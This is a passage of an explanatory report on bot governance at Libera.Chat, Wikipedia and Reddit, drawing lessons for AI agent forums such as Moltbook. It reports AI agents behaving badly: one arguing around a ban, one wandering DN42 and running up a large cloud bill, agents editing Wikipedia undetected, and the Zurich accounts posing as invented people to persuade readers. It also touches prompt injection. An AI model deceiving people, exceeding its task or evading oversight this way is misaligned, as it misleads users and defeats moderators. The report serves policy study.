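Libera.Chat's anti-spam bot, ozone, disconnects spammers and bans them from the network. Libera.Chat's *Network bots* explains that moderators can invite ozone when spam bots target their channel, and that ozone may enter uninvited if it detects an attack. It can mistake a talkative bot for a spammer, which is another reason to give legitimate bots voice.

If ozone bans a legitimate user, a moderator can use a command to make it lift the ban. Moderators who don't want ozone in their channel can eject it, and it won't return. Libera.Chat's network policies acknowledge false positives in spam prevention and give an email address for appeals. Neither document includes an error rate for ozone.

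A second bot, litharge, prompts moderators for a duration and a reason when they ban someone, and removes the ban when it expires. This makes short bans practical, because moderators don't have to remember to lift them. An agent forum could use the same method to suspend an account while its operator fixes a fault.

Both bots depend on people who know the channel. Ozone's mistakes are easy to reverse if a moderator notices that a familiar member has disappeared. In a submolt run by an agent, a wrongly banned member might have to complain before anyone noticed.

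### What networks require of bots and their operators

Most bot rules on these networks concern the people responsible for the bots. EsperNet advises asking a channel's moderators before bringing in a bot. For bots that host games, it also says a moderator or the bot's controller should be present while the bot runs. ICQ-Chat's *Network Bot policy* requires both the bot and its owner to register, and staff may warn, eject or ban bots under the same rules as people. Unlike Wikipedia, none of these networks reviews a bot's code or task in advance.

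Libera.Chat has the most detailed rules for bots, which *Monthly General Meeting, May 2026* (moonmoon, 2026) sets out in full. Every bot needs a clear label and some way to identify its operator, and at least one operator must be reachable on the network. Channel moderators must give explicit permission before a bot joins, and the operator must request it without using a language model.

A bot can't be its own operator or operate other bots, so a person can be held responsible for each one. If the network has banned a person, it bans their bots too. Staff may hold operators responsible for output they didn't directly cause, particularly if they refused to use reasonable safeguards. Someone who provokes a bot into breaking the rules may share the blame. Applied to AI agents, this rule would let staff punish the author of a prompt injection as well as, or instead of, the operator whose agent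 obeyed it.

The two networks also restrict conversation between bots. EsperNet prohibits channels meant mainly for bots to talk to each other. Libera.Chat requires staff permission to use the network for communication between bots, although bots in the same channel may incidentally process each other's messages. It is unlikely to permit bots to exchange information that no human is meant to read.

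An agent forum would break both rules in normal use. IRC's methods developed in settings where bots joined conversations between humans, and someone could usually complain when a bot misbehaved. Requiring a reachable operator doesn't depend on that setting, so an agent forum could do the same, but it would be harder for one to rely on moderators noticing problems.

### Libera.Chat's rules on language models

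Libera.Chat initially allowed language models. In an etiquette guide published before 2026, its staff asked people to disclose them and required anyone running an interactive bot in someone else's channel to get permission.

The May 2026 policy, which members approved unanimously, is much stricter. Channels exclude language models unless their moderators explicitly opt in. Because a model may send what it reads to an outside company, the policy treats any processing of a channel's messages as public logging, which needs prior permission. It makes no exception for models running on the operator's own computer, since staff can't verify where a model runs.

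If a bot uses a language model, its operator or another person who has agreed to take on the job must also keep a client connected to every channel the bot joins. This makes a responsible person easier to find but doesn't guarantee that they are paying attention, because IRC users often leave a client connected while they sleep or work.

Under the policy, a prompt doesn't count as a safeguard, because staff assume that a model might take any action its software allows, whatever its instructions are. If an agent has a command for joining channels, the operator has to remove it, not just tell the agent never to use it. Moltbook, by contrast, relies on its instruction file to shape what agents do.

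These rules allow a bot that answers questions in a channel that has invited it, but they prohibit an ordinary OpenClaw agent because it acts without waiting for a request. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that people were still connecting agents built on OpenClaw and Hermes, another agent program. Several operators had sent emails suggesting they thought the policy didn't apply to their software.

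Members at the meeting considered naming prohibited programs as examples but decided against it. They believed that agents and their operators tend to read a list of examples, not find themselves on it and conclude that they are exempt. The agent on Toot Wales argued this way in September. According to jaz, it listed the policy's examples of prohibited activity in its appeal, such as mirroring content and automated hashtag posting, and said it had done none of them.

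Leaving out examples hadn't solved the problem either, because the operators who emailed Libera.Chat thought a policy that named no software didn't apply to them. Members settled on clearer wording in the frequently asked questions, which is now online. It says the policy is broadly incompatible with agentic frameworks, meaning connections where a language model could act without a human initiating the action. With this wording, staff don't need to list products or wait for misconduct. However, they can't inspect an agent's settings from outside, so they can apply the test only to agents they recognise.

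July's meeting also reaffirmed that Libera.Chat should ban software that could "wander" between channels, citing trouble that agents had caused for their own operators. A case from May shows how costly such trouble can be, although the minutes don't mention it. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes an agent whose operator had told it to join and index DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. The agent caused disorder in the project's IRC channel, and its operator shut it down only after 24 hours. Amazon's cloud service then billed the operator $6,531.30.

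### The argument over bot mode

Members also discussed whether bots should have to identify themselves through software. *Bot Mode* (Oaks, 2021) specifies a setting that lets a client mark itself as a bot. The mark appears when someone looks up the client, and servers should also attach it to every message the bot sends. Libera.Chat didn't yet offer the setting in July. *New And Upcoming IRCv3 Features*, by the staff member who signs as She, had earlier identified two obstacles: making the setting work with the network's account services and getting bots to use it.

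Members at the July meeting quickly leaned towards requiring bot mode for bots that send text written by language models, but they disagreed about whether to require it for all bots. Some wanted only a strong recommendation. Others thought a recommendation would be unenforceable and that even a weakly enforced requirement might be better, but members also disliked deliberately enforcing a rule weakly for years. They postponed the decision until January 2027, when they will also review the language-model policy.

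Libera.Chat has since switched bot mode on, as the same staff member announced in *New And Upcoming Features* ahead of the 2026 holiday season. The network strongly recommends that bots set the mode before joining any channel, and they can't change it while they are in one. A matching channel setting keeps marked bots out unless moderators have exempted them, and stops them from speaking without voice or moderator status.

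Staff can be reasonably sure that a marked bot in a channel with this setting has permission to be there. But the mark doesn't identify the bot's operator, and a bot that never declares itself avoids the restriction. The mark would help moderators even less on Moltbook, where almost every account would carry it. They would still need to know who runs each agent and how to reach that person.

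## The record of Wikipedia: approval, speed limits and operators who answer for their bots

Programs have edited Wikipedia almost since it opened in 2001, and volunteers on the English edition have written more detailed rules for them than the IRC networks have. Unlike IRC bots, which mostly post messages, Wikipedia bots change pages that other people wrote, and a bot may change thousands before anyone checks. The rules therefore focus on establishing what a bot will do before it starts, and who repairs the damage if it goes wrong.

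### Rambot and the first policy

In October 2002, an editor called Ram-Man used a program named rambot to write articles about American towns from census tables. The program created about 30,000 articles in nine days, according to Wikipedia's *History of Wikipedia bots*. The English edition had only about 50,000 at the time, as reframetech, a German project on algorithms, points out. An error in the source data corrupted some 2,000 of the new articles. Rambot's edits also crowded everyone else's out of Recent Changes, the page where volunteers look for bad edits.

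Wikipedia's *Bots/Archive 1* records the argument that followed. Many editors liked the articles because people looking up their home town would find something to add to. But one asked how anybody would undo vandalism spread across five thousand pages. Others wanted rambot to slow down to a page a minute, or 100 an hour, so that people could find problems in time.

Ram-Man replied that slowing the bot would also slow its repairs. At one edit every 30 seconds, any correction to the whole set would take about two weeks. Rambot had already fixed the 2,000 corrupted articles, which would have been miserable to do by hand.

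One participant proposed requiring a bot's maker to show that it was useful, harmless and "not a server hog". Ram-Man also asked for a policy, with a public list of running bots, their network addresses and what each was doing. Several people wanted bots to register so that readers of Recent Changes could filter them out. The current rules still include most of these ideas.

### Getting a bot approved

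Wikipedia's bot policy requires approval for each task before a bot edits pages, uploads files or creates accounts. The main exceptions are small tests on practice pages and bots that affect only their operator's own pages.

The operator files a public request describing the task, how often the bot will run and whether a person will supervise it. The request should link to discussions showing that other editors want the work done. The operator should be an editor in good standing with experience of similar work. Volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group, whom the community selects for technical skill, review the request, and any other editor may comment.

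A member of the group usually authorises a short trial. The operator must check the trial edits and repair any mistakes. If the trial goes well, the group approves the task, and a senior volunteer called a bureaucrat gives the bot's account a flag. The flag lifts some of the software's technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default view of Recent Changes, which prevents the flooding that rambot caused.

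Each bot has its own account, normally with "bot" in the name, and its page must prominently identify the operator's account. An entirely new task usually needs another request, though approval can apparently be quick for an operator with a good record. In February 2013, Adam Shoreland applied to have his bot, Addbot, remove obsolete links. It was the bot's 32nd application, and the group approved it within two days, according to *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017).

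Approval doesn't guarantee that people will like a bot. A trial can show whether it works, but people may discover only afterwards that they dislike what it does. In 2006, an editor called Hagerman got approval for a program that added missing signatures to comments. According to Reframetech, it worked as intended but still angered people, some of whom objected to a program altering what they had written. Hagerman let individuals opt out, then added a way to keep the bot off particular pages, which other programmers copied.

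Reviewers may never see the bot's code. The policy encourages all operators to publish it, but only those whose bots have administrator powers must show it on request. For other bots, the trial provides much of the evidence. Relying on a trial is reasonable for fixed code, because a program that updates a hundred links correctly will probably update the next thousand similar links correctly too.

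### Speed limits and maxlag

*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) put the usual minimum gap between a bot's edits at ten seconds, or five for bots that undo vandalism. The current policy sets a norm of at most 20 edits a minute, or one every three seconds, unless a faster rate is explicitly approved. Bots on trial or doing non-urgent work should run slowly enough for people to review their edits, and bots without a flag should run slower than those with one.

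A bot running continuously at those three speeds could make 8,640, 17,280 or 28,800 edits a day. At the current norm, rambot could have written its 30,000 articles in 25 hours, so the speed limit alone would hardly have restrained it. The approval rule would have, because anyone planning to create articles automatically on a large scale now needs permission first. Editors have suggested that "large" means more than 25 or 50 pages.

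An approved Wikipedia bot could make 100 edits in five minutes, which equals Moltbook's first daily allowance for comments. Wikipedia can allow this speed because reviewers have already agreed what the edits will be. Moltbook has no such review, so it has to rely more on rate limits.

The policy also suggests a setting called maxlag, which lets a bot run fast when the site is quiet and slows it down to make way for people when the site is busy. Wikipedia keeps several copies of its database, and at busy times the copies fall behind the original. A bot can attach a maximum delay, say five seconds, to each request it sends. If the copies are further behind than that, the server refuses the request, and the bot waits before trying again.

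Maxlag is partly voluntary, because the server refuses requests but the programmer decides whether to include the setting. On an agent forum, moderators' attention is likely to run out before server capacity does. Moltbook could apply the same idea to moderation by lowering everyone's posting limit whenever the queue of unchecked posts grew too long. It would have to enforce the limit on its own server, since spammers wouldn't choose to make their agents wait.

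### Stopping a bot and reaching its operator

Many bots have a stop button on their user page. In one common design, the bot reads a particular wiki page before acting and stops if someone has changed the text there. Other editors can halt the bot this way without waiting for an administrator, although to prevent abuse the operator may restrict who can edit the page.

Under the bot policy, editors should first try the bot's stop button and then discuss the fault with its operator. If there is no button or the matter is urgent, they can ask an administrator to block the account. Administrators may block any bot that runs without approval or operates outside its approved task. If they suspect either, they should impose an indefinite "soft" block, which stops the account but lets its operator edit under another.

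An indefinite block has no expiry date, so the bot stays blocked until its operator deals with the problem. This suits accidents much better than a fixed penalty, because an attentive operator can get a bot running again in an afternoon, while a bot whose operator has lost interest stays blocked.

A stop button, like IRC's NOTICE rule, is more reliable when it is written into a bot's code than when it is a line in an agent's instructions. A forum could avoid this problem by putting the switch on its own server and refusing posts from any paused agent.

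Every approved bot has an operator, an editor who answers for it. Wikipedia treats the bot as one of the operator's alternative accounts, and all the usual policies apply. The operator must repair any damage it causes and respond promptly and civilly to questions. Geiger and Halfaker note that the Bot Approvals Group can revoke a bot's approval if its operator fails to respond.

The group has authority only over bots and their tasks. Complaints about a bot's operator go through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute resolution, which can end at the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel that rules on the most serious disputes. Someone who runs an unapproved bot may face personal sanctions as well as losing the bot. If an administrator loses that role, any of their bots with administrator powers lose those powers at the same time.

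These sanctions deter operators because they have something to lose. A bot operator typically edits under a personal account with a history that other editors know, and rebuilding that history would take years. Wikipedia doesn't need to collect real names for this, since a pseudonym with a long record is enough. By contrast, the owners of the mostly blank X accounts behind Moltbook's agents would lose very little if those accounts were barred.

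The policy also means nobody has to establish whether a person or a program made an edit. Anyone who makes high-speed or large-scale edits that go against consensus, or that contain errors an attentive person would have avoided, must stop, whether they edit by bot, by script or by hand. Moltbook's moderators could use a similar rule for spam.

### Do Wikipedia's bots fight each other?

The Bot Approvals Group reviews bots one at a time, so two bots might each pass and then undo each other's work. Tsvetkova and colleagues looked for such conflicts in 13 language editions over Wikipedia's first ten years. They identified 1,549 bots and compared the full text of each article after every edit. When an edit restored an earlier version exactly, they counted it as a revert of whoever made the first edit after that version.

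Over the decade, bots on the English edition reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while human editors reverted other people an average of three times each. Among pairs of English bots where at least one had reverted the other, 46% had reverted each other, compared with 9% of such pairs of people. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even bots built to help can keep reverting each other, and blamed this on their owners having no formal way to coordinate.

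The averages exaggerate the problem because bots edit so much. On English Wikipedia, reverts of other bots made up 0.2% of bots' edits, while reverts of other people made up 7.9% of people's edits. Bots may also revert edits for reasons unrelated to disagreement, which was Geiger and Halfaker's main objection.

They give the example of an article on relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009, an editor changed the punctuation in its title, and a bot called Xqbot updated a page that forwarded readers to it. Seven months later, another editor changed the title back, and DarknessBot updated the same page. By Tsvetkova and colleagues' method, DarknessBot had reverted Xqbot, yet both bots were running identical code and updating the page to match the editors' changes.

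Geiger and Halfaker collected 924,945 reverts between bots in seven language editions from 2001 to 2016, of which 561,936 were in articles. For 93.9% of those, the reverted bot never responded on the same page. The median time between an edit and its reversal was 62 days, which is long for bots in conflict. They sorted the reverts by matching the short descriptions that bots leave with their edits against more than 60 text patterns, and checked random samples by hand. Two kinds of link maintenance accounted for 95.8% of the reverts.

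They estimated that at most 4% of reverts in articles were genuine conflict. When they counted only repeated reverts within 180 days that they couldn't explain as routine work, the estimate fell to 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5%.

The figures of 46% and 93.9% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Tsvetkova and colleagues asked whether two bots had ever reverted each other anywhere on the site. Two busy link-fixing bots could easily do so on separate articles without either responding to the other. Geiger and Halfaker asked whether two bots went back and forth on one page, which is closer to what most people would call a fight.

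Geiger and Halfaker's reading is more convincing, though their evidence also has weaknesses. They relied heavily on the bots' own edit descriptions, which can be wrong, and both had long been involved with Wikipedia. Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts it. But they published their code and data, and Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves traced most of the disagreement between bots to those that maintained links between languages. Tsvetkova and colleagues believed this disagreement had ended after the links moved to a central database in 2013.

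As part of the same move, Addbot had permission to remove links that the new database had made redundant. In doing so, it reverted 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days that March, a count that could misleadingly suggest the bot was out of control.

Some fights between bots were real. In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references that it was supposed to repair, and AnomieBOT kept restoring them. They went back and forth 41 times on one page in four days and made 396 reverts across 15 pages. Throughout, CyberBot II wrongly described its edits as rescuing sources. When editors complained, its developer switched it off, fixed the bug, restarted it and explained what had happened.

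A slower conflict lasted much longer. Mathbot wrote certain links in a format that FrescoBot was programmed to shorten, and the two bots undid each other's work from April 2010 to October 2012. Because FrescoBot returned to the links only every month or two, no speed limit would have caught the conflict, and nobody noticed it for more than two years.

Wikipedians had already found and settled every case of conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, usually by talking to the bots' developers. The two researchers argue that a bot and its developer should be studied as a single unit. That is harder on Moltbook, where an agent may run unattended. Anyone counting how often agents contradict each other there would also need to read the exchanges closely, as Geiger and Halfaker did, before calling them conflict.

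### ClueBot NG and automatic moderation

ClueBot NG undoes vandalism on English Wikipedia without a person approving each revert. It scores each new edit by how likely it is to be vandalism and reverts those that score above a threshold.

Wikipedia's bot policy normally discourages unsupervised judgement by bots. Bots generally may not correct spelling on their own, because a program can't foresee every case where an odd spelling is right. The policy makes an exception for undoing vandalism at a "community-accepted false positive rate", meaning the share of good edits that the bot wrongly removes. Editors decide how many such mistakes to tolerate, and the programmers set the bot's threshold to match.

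At a false positive rate of 0.1%, for example, a bot that checked 100,000 good edits would wrongly undo 100 of them. At 1%, it would wrongly undo 1,000 but also catch more vandalism. The exception makes sense because vandalism does harm until it is removed, and anyone can restore a wrongly reverted edit. Speed matters even more on an agent forum, where replies can come within seconds.

ClueBot NG broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker used these breakdowns as natural experiments in an earlier study. While the bot was off, people and other tools still caught vandalism, but they took almost twice as long to remove damaging edits.

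The bot leaves decisions about editors to human administrators. After reverting an especially bad edit, it can report the editor on a page that administrators watch, and other bots clear the report once an administrator has dealt with it. Geiger and Halfaker found 54,946 reverts between bots on that page, nearly all of which would look like fighting to someone who didn't know what the page was for.

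Fast reverting may have driven away newcomers who meant well. Reframetech, drawing on Geiger and Halfaker's research, reports that the share of first-time editors acting in good faith stayed constant over the years, while the share whose work was reverted, often within seconds, rose rapidly.

Having a person make each decision doesn't necessarily help. The German Wikipedia doesn't let bots remove people's contributions on their own. Its volunteers use Huggle, a program that picks out suspicious edits for a human to judge, yet the German edition has also struggled to keep editors. Huggle users answered only 7% of the questions they received about their reverts, and for a newcomer who gets no reply, being reverted by a human is much the same as being reverted by a bot. An appeal process for an AI moderator would need someone with time to answer.

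### Agents that edit at a human pace

Wikipedia's approval process assumes that a bot will keep doing what it did in its trial. An agent may not, since its operator can change its model or persona file afterwards. An agent also has no fixed task for reviewers to approve. Reviewers could read all of its code and still learn little about what it would write, because that depends mostly on the model and on what the agent reads.

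Editors could spot older bots by their hundreds of edits an hour, but an agent can work more slowly. From mid-February 2026, editors debated this problem on the Village Pump, Wikipedia's general discussion page. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports more than 140 comments from over 36 participants. Some thought the rule on bot-like editing already covered agents. Others replied that an agent could edit at a person's pace and volume, and so do harm without triggering a rule about high-speed or large-scale edits.

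Both sides had a point. The approval requirement applies to automated editing at any speed, and an administrator blocked one agent, TomWikiAssist, for operating as an unregistered bot, ForkLog reported. Wikipedia therefore already had the authority to act, but it lacks a dependable way to notice an agent that edits slowly and doesn't declare itself. One participant in the debate thought anyone in the thread could run such an agent undetected.

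The approval rule may even encourage operators to conceal their agents. Reviewers would probably refuse an application for an agent that writes articles by its own judgement, whereas an operator who doesn't apply might go unnoticed for months. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, which had connected through home internet addresses and ignored warnings. Moltbook welcomes agents, so it doesn't create this incentive, but any forum that reserves privileges for approved agents would.

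On 20 March, editors adopted a guideline that regulates the text instead of the account. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reported that the guideline prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", with some exceptions. The vote was 40 to 2, according to the article's author, Maiberg. The previous rule had covered only new articles written from scratch, and reports about AI text had been overwhelming editors.

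People may still ask a model to suggest edits to their own writing, provided they review them and the model adds no content of its own. Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to 'generate or rewrite' articles* (2026) notes that they can also use one for translation. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the guideline, had agents in mind as well as people with chatbots. Lebleu warned in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause far more disruption than a human editor. David Lovett, another veteran editor, liked the guideline's spirit but thought it too lenient.

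Because the guideline applies to anyone's text, editors can remove text without proving that an agent was involved. They still have to recognise that a model wrote it, which gets harder as models write better. An agent that only argues on discussion pages isn't producing article content, so editors have to rely on the bot policy instead. An agent forum couldn't use the guideline, since it would prohibit nearly every post.

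In AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Jimmy Wales said agents could alert editors to obscure news that people would otherwise miss, but that Wikipedia wouldn't let them edit directly because they aren't trustworthy enough. A person would decide what to do with each alert, much as administrators do when ClueBot NG reports a vandal.

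## The record of Reddit: karma, automatic rules and undisclosed AI accounts

Reddit has no equivalent of Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group. Anyone can open an account in a minute or two, and for most of the site's history a program could start posting without anyone reviewing it first. Volunteer moderators in more than 100,000 communities, called subreddits, decide how wary to be of newcomers. Moltbook copied Reddit's layout, voting and karma, so Reddit's experience should apply to it more directly than that of other older sites.

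### Thresholds, request limits and shadow bans

Many subreddits hide posts from accounts that are only a few days old or have too little karma (vote score). Moderators often keep the exact thresholds secret so spammers can't aim for them.

These thresholds are a form of newcomers' dues and, as theory predicts, they hinder legitimate newcomers. In a statement quoted by Stuff (2026) in August, Reddit listed account age and karma thresholds among the "invisible barriers" facing new users. Scott replies in *Reddit mods* that the barrier that frustrates a first-time poster also stops someone who has opened a new account to evade a ban, so moderators can't lower it for one without lowering it for the other.

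Spammers can also pay to get past karma thresholds. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that old accounts are traded and that upvotes were on sale for $0.02 each. If each upvote added a point of karma, a threshold of 100 would cost $2 to pass. That would deter a spammer who expects to earn a few cents before a ban, but not a company promoting a product.

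Reddit tries to cancel bought votes, and said in July that it had been revoking nearly two million inauthentic votes a day, according to Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026). It also offers moderators a Reputation Filter, which combines karma with other signals such as whether the account is verified. Reddit has said moderators reverse this filter's removals less often than those made by simple karma and account-age limits.

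Reddit's limits on software access restrain people who copy the site's data in bulk, but they hardly affect spammers. Programs usually reach Reddit through its API, an interface for reading and posting without a browser. In 2023 Reddit began charging heavy users of the API, though Fortune (2023) reported that 98% of apps would keep free access, as would moderators' bots. The free allowance was 100 requests a minute for each registered app, or 144,000 a day, and a spammer needs only one request to publish a comment.

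Reddit has also long used shadow bans, which hide an account's posts from everyone else. The spammer gets no warning and may keep posting without realizing that nobody can see the posts. A suspicious person can discover the ban by viewing their profile while logged out, and an agent could run the same check if its operator had asked it to. An abandoned agent might post unseen for months. A shadow ban is a bad way to treat an agent with a fixable fault, because its operator isn't told that anything is wrong.

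### One AutoModerator rule, step by step

Most subreddits apply their thresholds through AutoModerator, a program that checks each new post and comment against a list of rules. Chad Birch wrote it in January 2012 to help moderate r/gaming, and Reddit adopted it across the site in 2015. Each subreddit's moderators write the rules as conditions and actions in a text file, and the program applies them without a language model.

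If a post contains a link and its author's account either is under seven days old or has less than 10 karma, a simple rule might hold the post for review and leave a comment explaining why.

Suppose someone who joined three days ago and has 40 karma posts a link to a repair manual. AutoModerator detects the link. The author has enough karma, but the account is too new, and failing either test is enough to trigger removal. AutoModerator hides the post from the subreddit, adds the explanatory comment, and places the post in the moderation queue, where items wait for human review (the queue is examined in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, 2025). A moderator can then approve the post, which makes it visible, or confirm the removal.

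A spammer with an eight-day-old account and 10 upvotes bought for about 20 cents would pass the same rule, because the rule checks the account's history and not the quality of the link.

Pattern-matching rules would still catch many posts on an agent forum. Posts minting crypto tokens made up more than half of what researchers collected in Moltbook's first twelve days, and these posts have to follow a set format so that other software can recognise them. One rule could hold nearly all of them for review, but it would do little about an agent that words every advertisement differently.

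In September 2026 Reddit began delaying reply notifications by a few seconds in subreddits that use its content filters, so that members aren't notified of replies the filters are about to remove. A tenth of first comments on Moltbook arrive within six seconds of the post, so an agent forum could also hold back the post itself for a few seconds. The delay would barely affect agents that visit every half hour.

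### What AutoModerator saved and where it erred

*Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (Jhaver, Birman and colleagues, 2019) is the main account of how moderators use the program. The researchers worked as Reddit moderators for over a year and interviewed 16 other moderators from five large subreddits, including r/politics, r/space and r/explainlikeimfive.

Moderators wanted help because of the scale of the work. MIT Technology Review's *Reddit's automoderator is the future of the internet, and deeply imperfect* (2019) reports the team's count of 17.4 million posts removed between March and October 2018, about 22% of all submissions and roughly 71,000 a day. The count doesn't separate AutoModerator's removals from others.

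AutoModerator is very reliable at finding a listed word or pattern, which spares volunteers time and exposure to unpleasant material. Moderators can also use it to tell authors what was wrong with a post, which Jhaver considered educational. Robert Peck, who moderated the picture forums r/pics and r/aww, told MIT Technology Review that it let him "batch process" posts. It could check image titles for punctuation typical of spam accounts, but it couldn't analyse the images.

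AutoModerator made most of its mistakes because its rules did not account for context. In 2016, a rule against obscene words would have held posts discussing Donald Trump's recorded remark about grabbing women, even though his wording was the subject of the discussion. Users whose posts were wrongly held had to ask moderators to restore them. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) notes that moderators often have to review what AutoModerator removes or flags and answer complaints about it.

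It is harder to tell whether the program saved time overall. In class reviews of the paper, Mohanty (2020) regretted that it did not compare subreddits with and without AutoModerator, and Jha (2020) pointed out that all 16 interviewees were men. Mohanty also noted that moderators' work had shifted from judging posts to maintaining the rules and stopping people from gaming them. After subreddits introduced moderation bots, their volunteers did about a fifth more policing, particularly over subjective rules. Automation seems to have moved their effort to harder cases without reducing it.

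Jhaver and colleagues called for tools to audit automatic rules. Song, Lee and colleagues (2022) built one, *ModSandbox*, after surveying and interviewing moderators who struggled with rules that removed good posts and missed bad ones. It helps moderators predict a rule's errors and improve the rule. This kind of testing suits AutoModerator because the same rule always gives the same result for the same post. But if spammers use agents that rewrite their posts after each removal, past posts will be a poorer guide to how a rule will perform on new ones.

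### BotDefense and its shared ban list

An account banned by one subreddit's moderators can still post in all the others. From 2019, a volunteer group called BotDefense addressed this by keeping a shared list of malicious bots. Moderators who joined let BotDefense's own bot ban listed accounts from their subreddits, so a decision to list an account applied in all of them. By July 2023, BotDefense covered 3,650 subreddits.

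Users reported suspicious accounts to BotDefense, which also developed algorithms to detect content theft. Many bots at the time copied other people's old posts and comments to collect karma. Their owners could then sell the accounts or use them to get past karma thresholds. A copy is good evidence because anyone can compare it with the original. The group also worked to ban fewer innocent accounts, which mattered more than usual because a mistake would shut someone out of thousands of subreddits at once.

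BotDefense added 10,070 accounts to the list in January 2023. Then Reddit cut off Pushshift, an outside archive of the site that BotDefense relied on, and in May the group made 5,517 bans, 45% fewer than in January. By July, when it announced its closure, the list held 144,926 accounts. Reddit had promised that moderators' bots would keep free access to the API, so the new charges alone don't explain the closure. The volunteers complained of API limits imposed without notice, the loss of Pushshift, and scaling problems that Reddit never fixed.

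BotDefense's list was small for a site of Reddit's size. Reddit now removes about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026), so it would match BotDefense's total in a day and a half. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because BotDefense was catching accounts that were still active after Reddit's own filters had run.

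Submolts on Moltbook could share a ban list in the same way, which would make losing an account more serious, but the operator would still lose only one account. BotDefense's best evidence, copied comments, would also be weaker there, because a language model can write a new comment as easily as a simple bot could copy an old one.

### SubredditSimulator, where one person ran every bot

Reddit had a forum full of bots long before Moltbook. Birch, who wrote AutoModerator, set up r/SubredditSimulator in 2015. People could read and vote, but only bots could post. Each bot imitated a different subreddit, using word sequences drawn from that subreddit's real comments. The results were mostly nonsense, and people enjoyed them for that reason. A successor, r/SubSimulatorGPT2, later did the same with an early language model.

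Birch ran all the bots and also controlled the forum, so he had little use for the tools that other moderators need. If the bots posted too often, he could adjust their schedule. If one posted something vile, he could delete the post and change the code that produced it. A ban would have punished nobody, and he had no reason to open extra accounts to get around his own limits.

Moltbook resembles this forum on the surface, but its agents belong to thousands of operators who can ignore its moderators. A firm that ran both the network and its agents, as Meta hopes to, would be closer to Birch's position, although its customers would still set the agents' goals.

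### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a subreddit with 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers posted from dozens of accounts without disclosing that a language model had written the comments. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 comments in total.

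Some of the AI accounts made up personal experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the invented identities. PC Gamer reported that the accounts' comments were three to six times more persuasive than those of humans.

The subreddit's moderators found out about the experiment because the researchers told them. Ho (2025) reported that this message was a "disclosure step" built into the study. The moderators informed their members on 26 April 2025. Reddit's systems may have caught some of the accounts, but the experiment ran for four months on a subreddit known for strict rules and careful moderation, and finished on the researchers' schedule.

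Reddit then issued formal legal demands over the experiment, which its top lawyer, Ben Lee, called "improper and highly unethical". The university told 404 Media that it was investigating and that the results would not be published. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university stood by its approval of the study but had given the lead researcher a warning.

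These penalties had some force because the researchers had named themselves and had an employer. Banning their accounts would not have hurt the researchers, who had finished using them. An anonymous operator who disclosed nothing would have faced neither legal action nor discipline by a university.

### What karma measures once accounts write well

A rate limit wouldn't have stopped the experiment. The accounts together posted 1,700 comments over four months, an average of about 14 a day. A single account could have posted all of them and stayed well under Moltbook's first cap of 100 comments a day.

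Karma would not have been much of an obstacle either. A karma threshold deters spammers only if writing comments people like takes effort. Anyone with a language model can now produce such comments with little effort, and an account that posts them earns its karma without buying votes or copying anyone. It also passes the age test if its operator waits. The threshold still stops careless spam, which is most spam, but moderators can no longer tell much about who is behind an account from the fact that it has passed.

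The experiment supports this argument without proving it. The researchers measured persuasion and didn't set out to test karma thresholds. Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that they also reviewed the comments before posting them. The accounts were therefore not fully autonomous, and human review may have removed mistakes that would have lowered an unsupervised agent's karma or revealed it as an AI.

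Votes also didn't reflect what people later objected to. Readers could judge whether an argument was good, but they couldn't check whether its author had really survived an assault. Agent forums allow machine authors, so a useful agent that earns karma by writing well may deserve it. The concern there is that an operator will build up a good record and then use it for something else. Karma on Moltbook is further complicated because agents cast most of the votes.

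### Labels and human checks in late 2026

In May 2025, soon after the experiment came to light, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would work with outside services to verify that users were human. Reddit published the detailed policy on 25 March 2026 under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026).

Since 31 March, accounts that use automation in permitted ways have carried an [App] label on their profiles. Developers get the label by registering the account. Reddit still lets people use AI to help them write, so the label depends on whether software runs the account, not on who wrote the text.

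Reddit asks an account to prove that a human runs it only when the account looks suspicious, for example because it posts unusually fast, so most accounts are never asked. Shopifreaks lists the accepted methods as passkeys, which are login credentials stored on a phone or security key, and biometric services such as Face ID and World ID. Reddit restricts accounts that fail. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) notes that the company doesn't want to learn anyone's real-world identity.

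A check like this shows that a person was present when Reddit asked, but not that the person wrote the comments. The Zurich researchers could have completed it, since they were reviewing each comment anyway. A passkey also doesn't show that a person has only one account. World ID is meant to be unique to each person, so it could enforce something like the single pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick recommended, but only if Reddit required it and limited each ID to one account.

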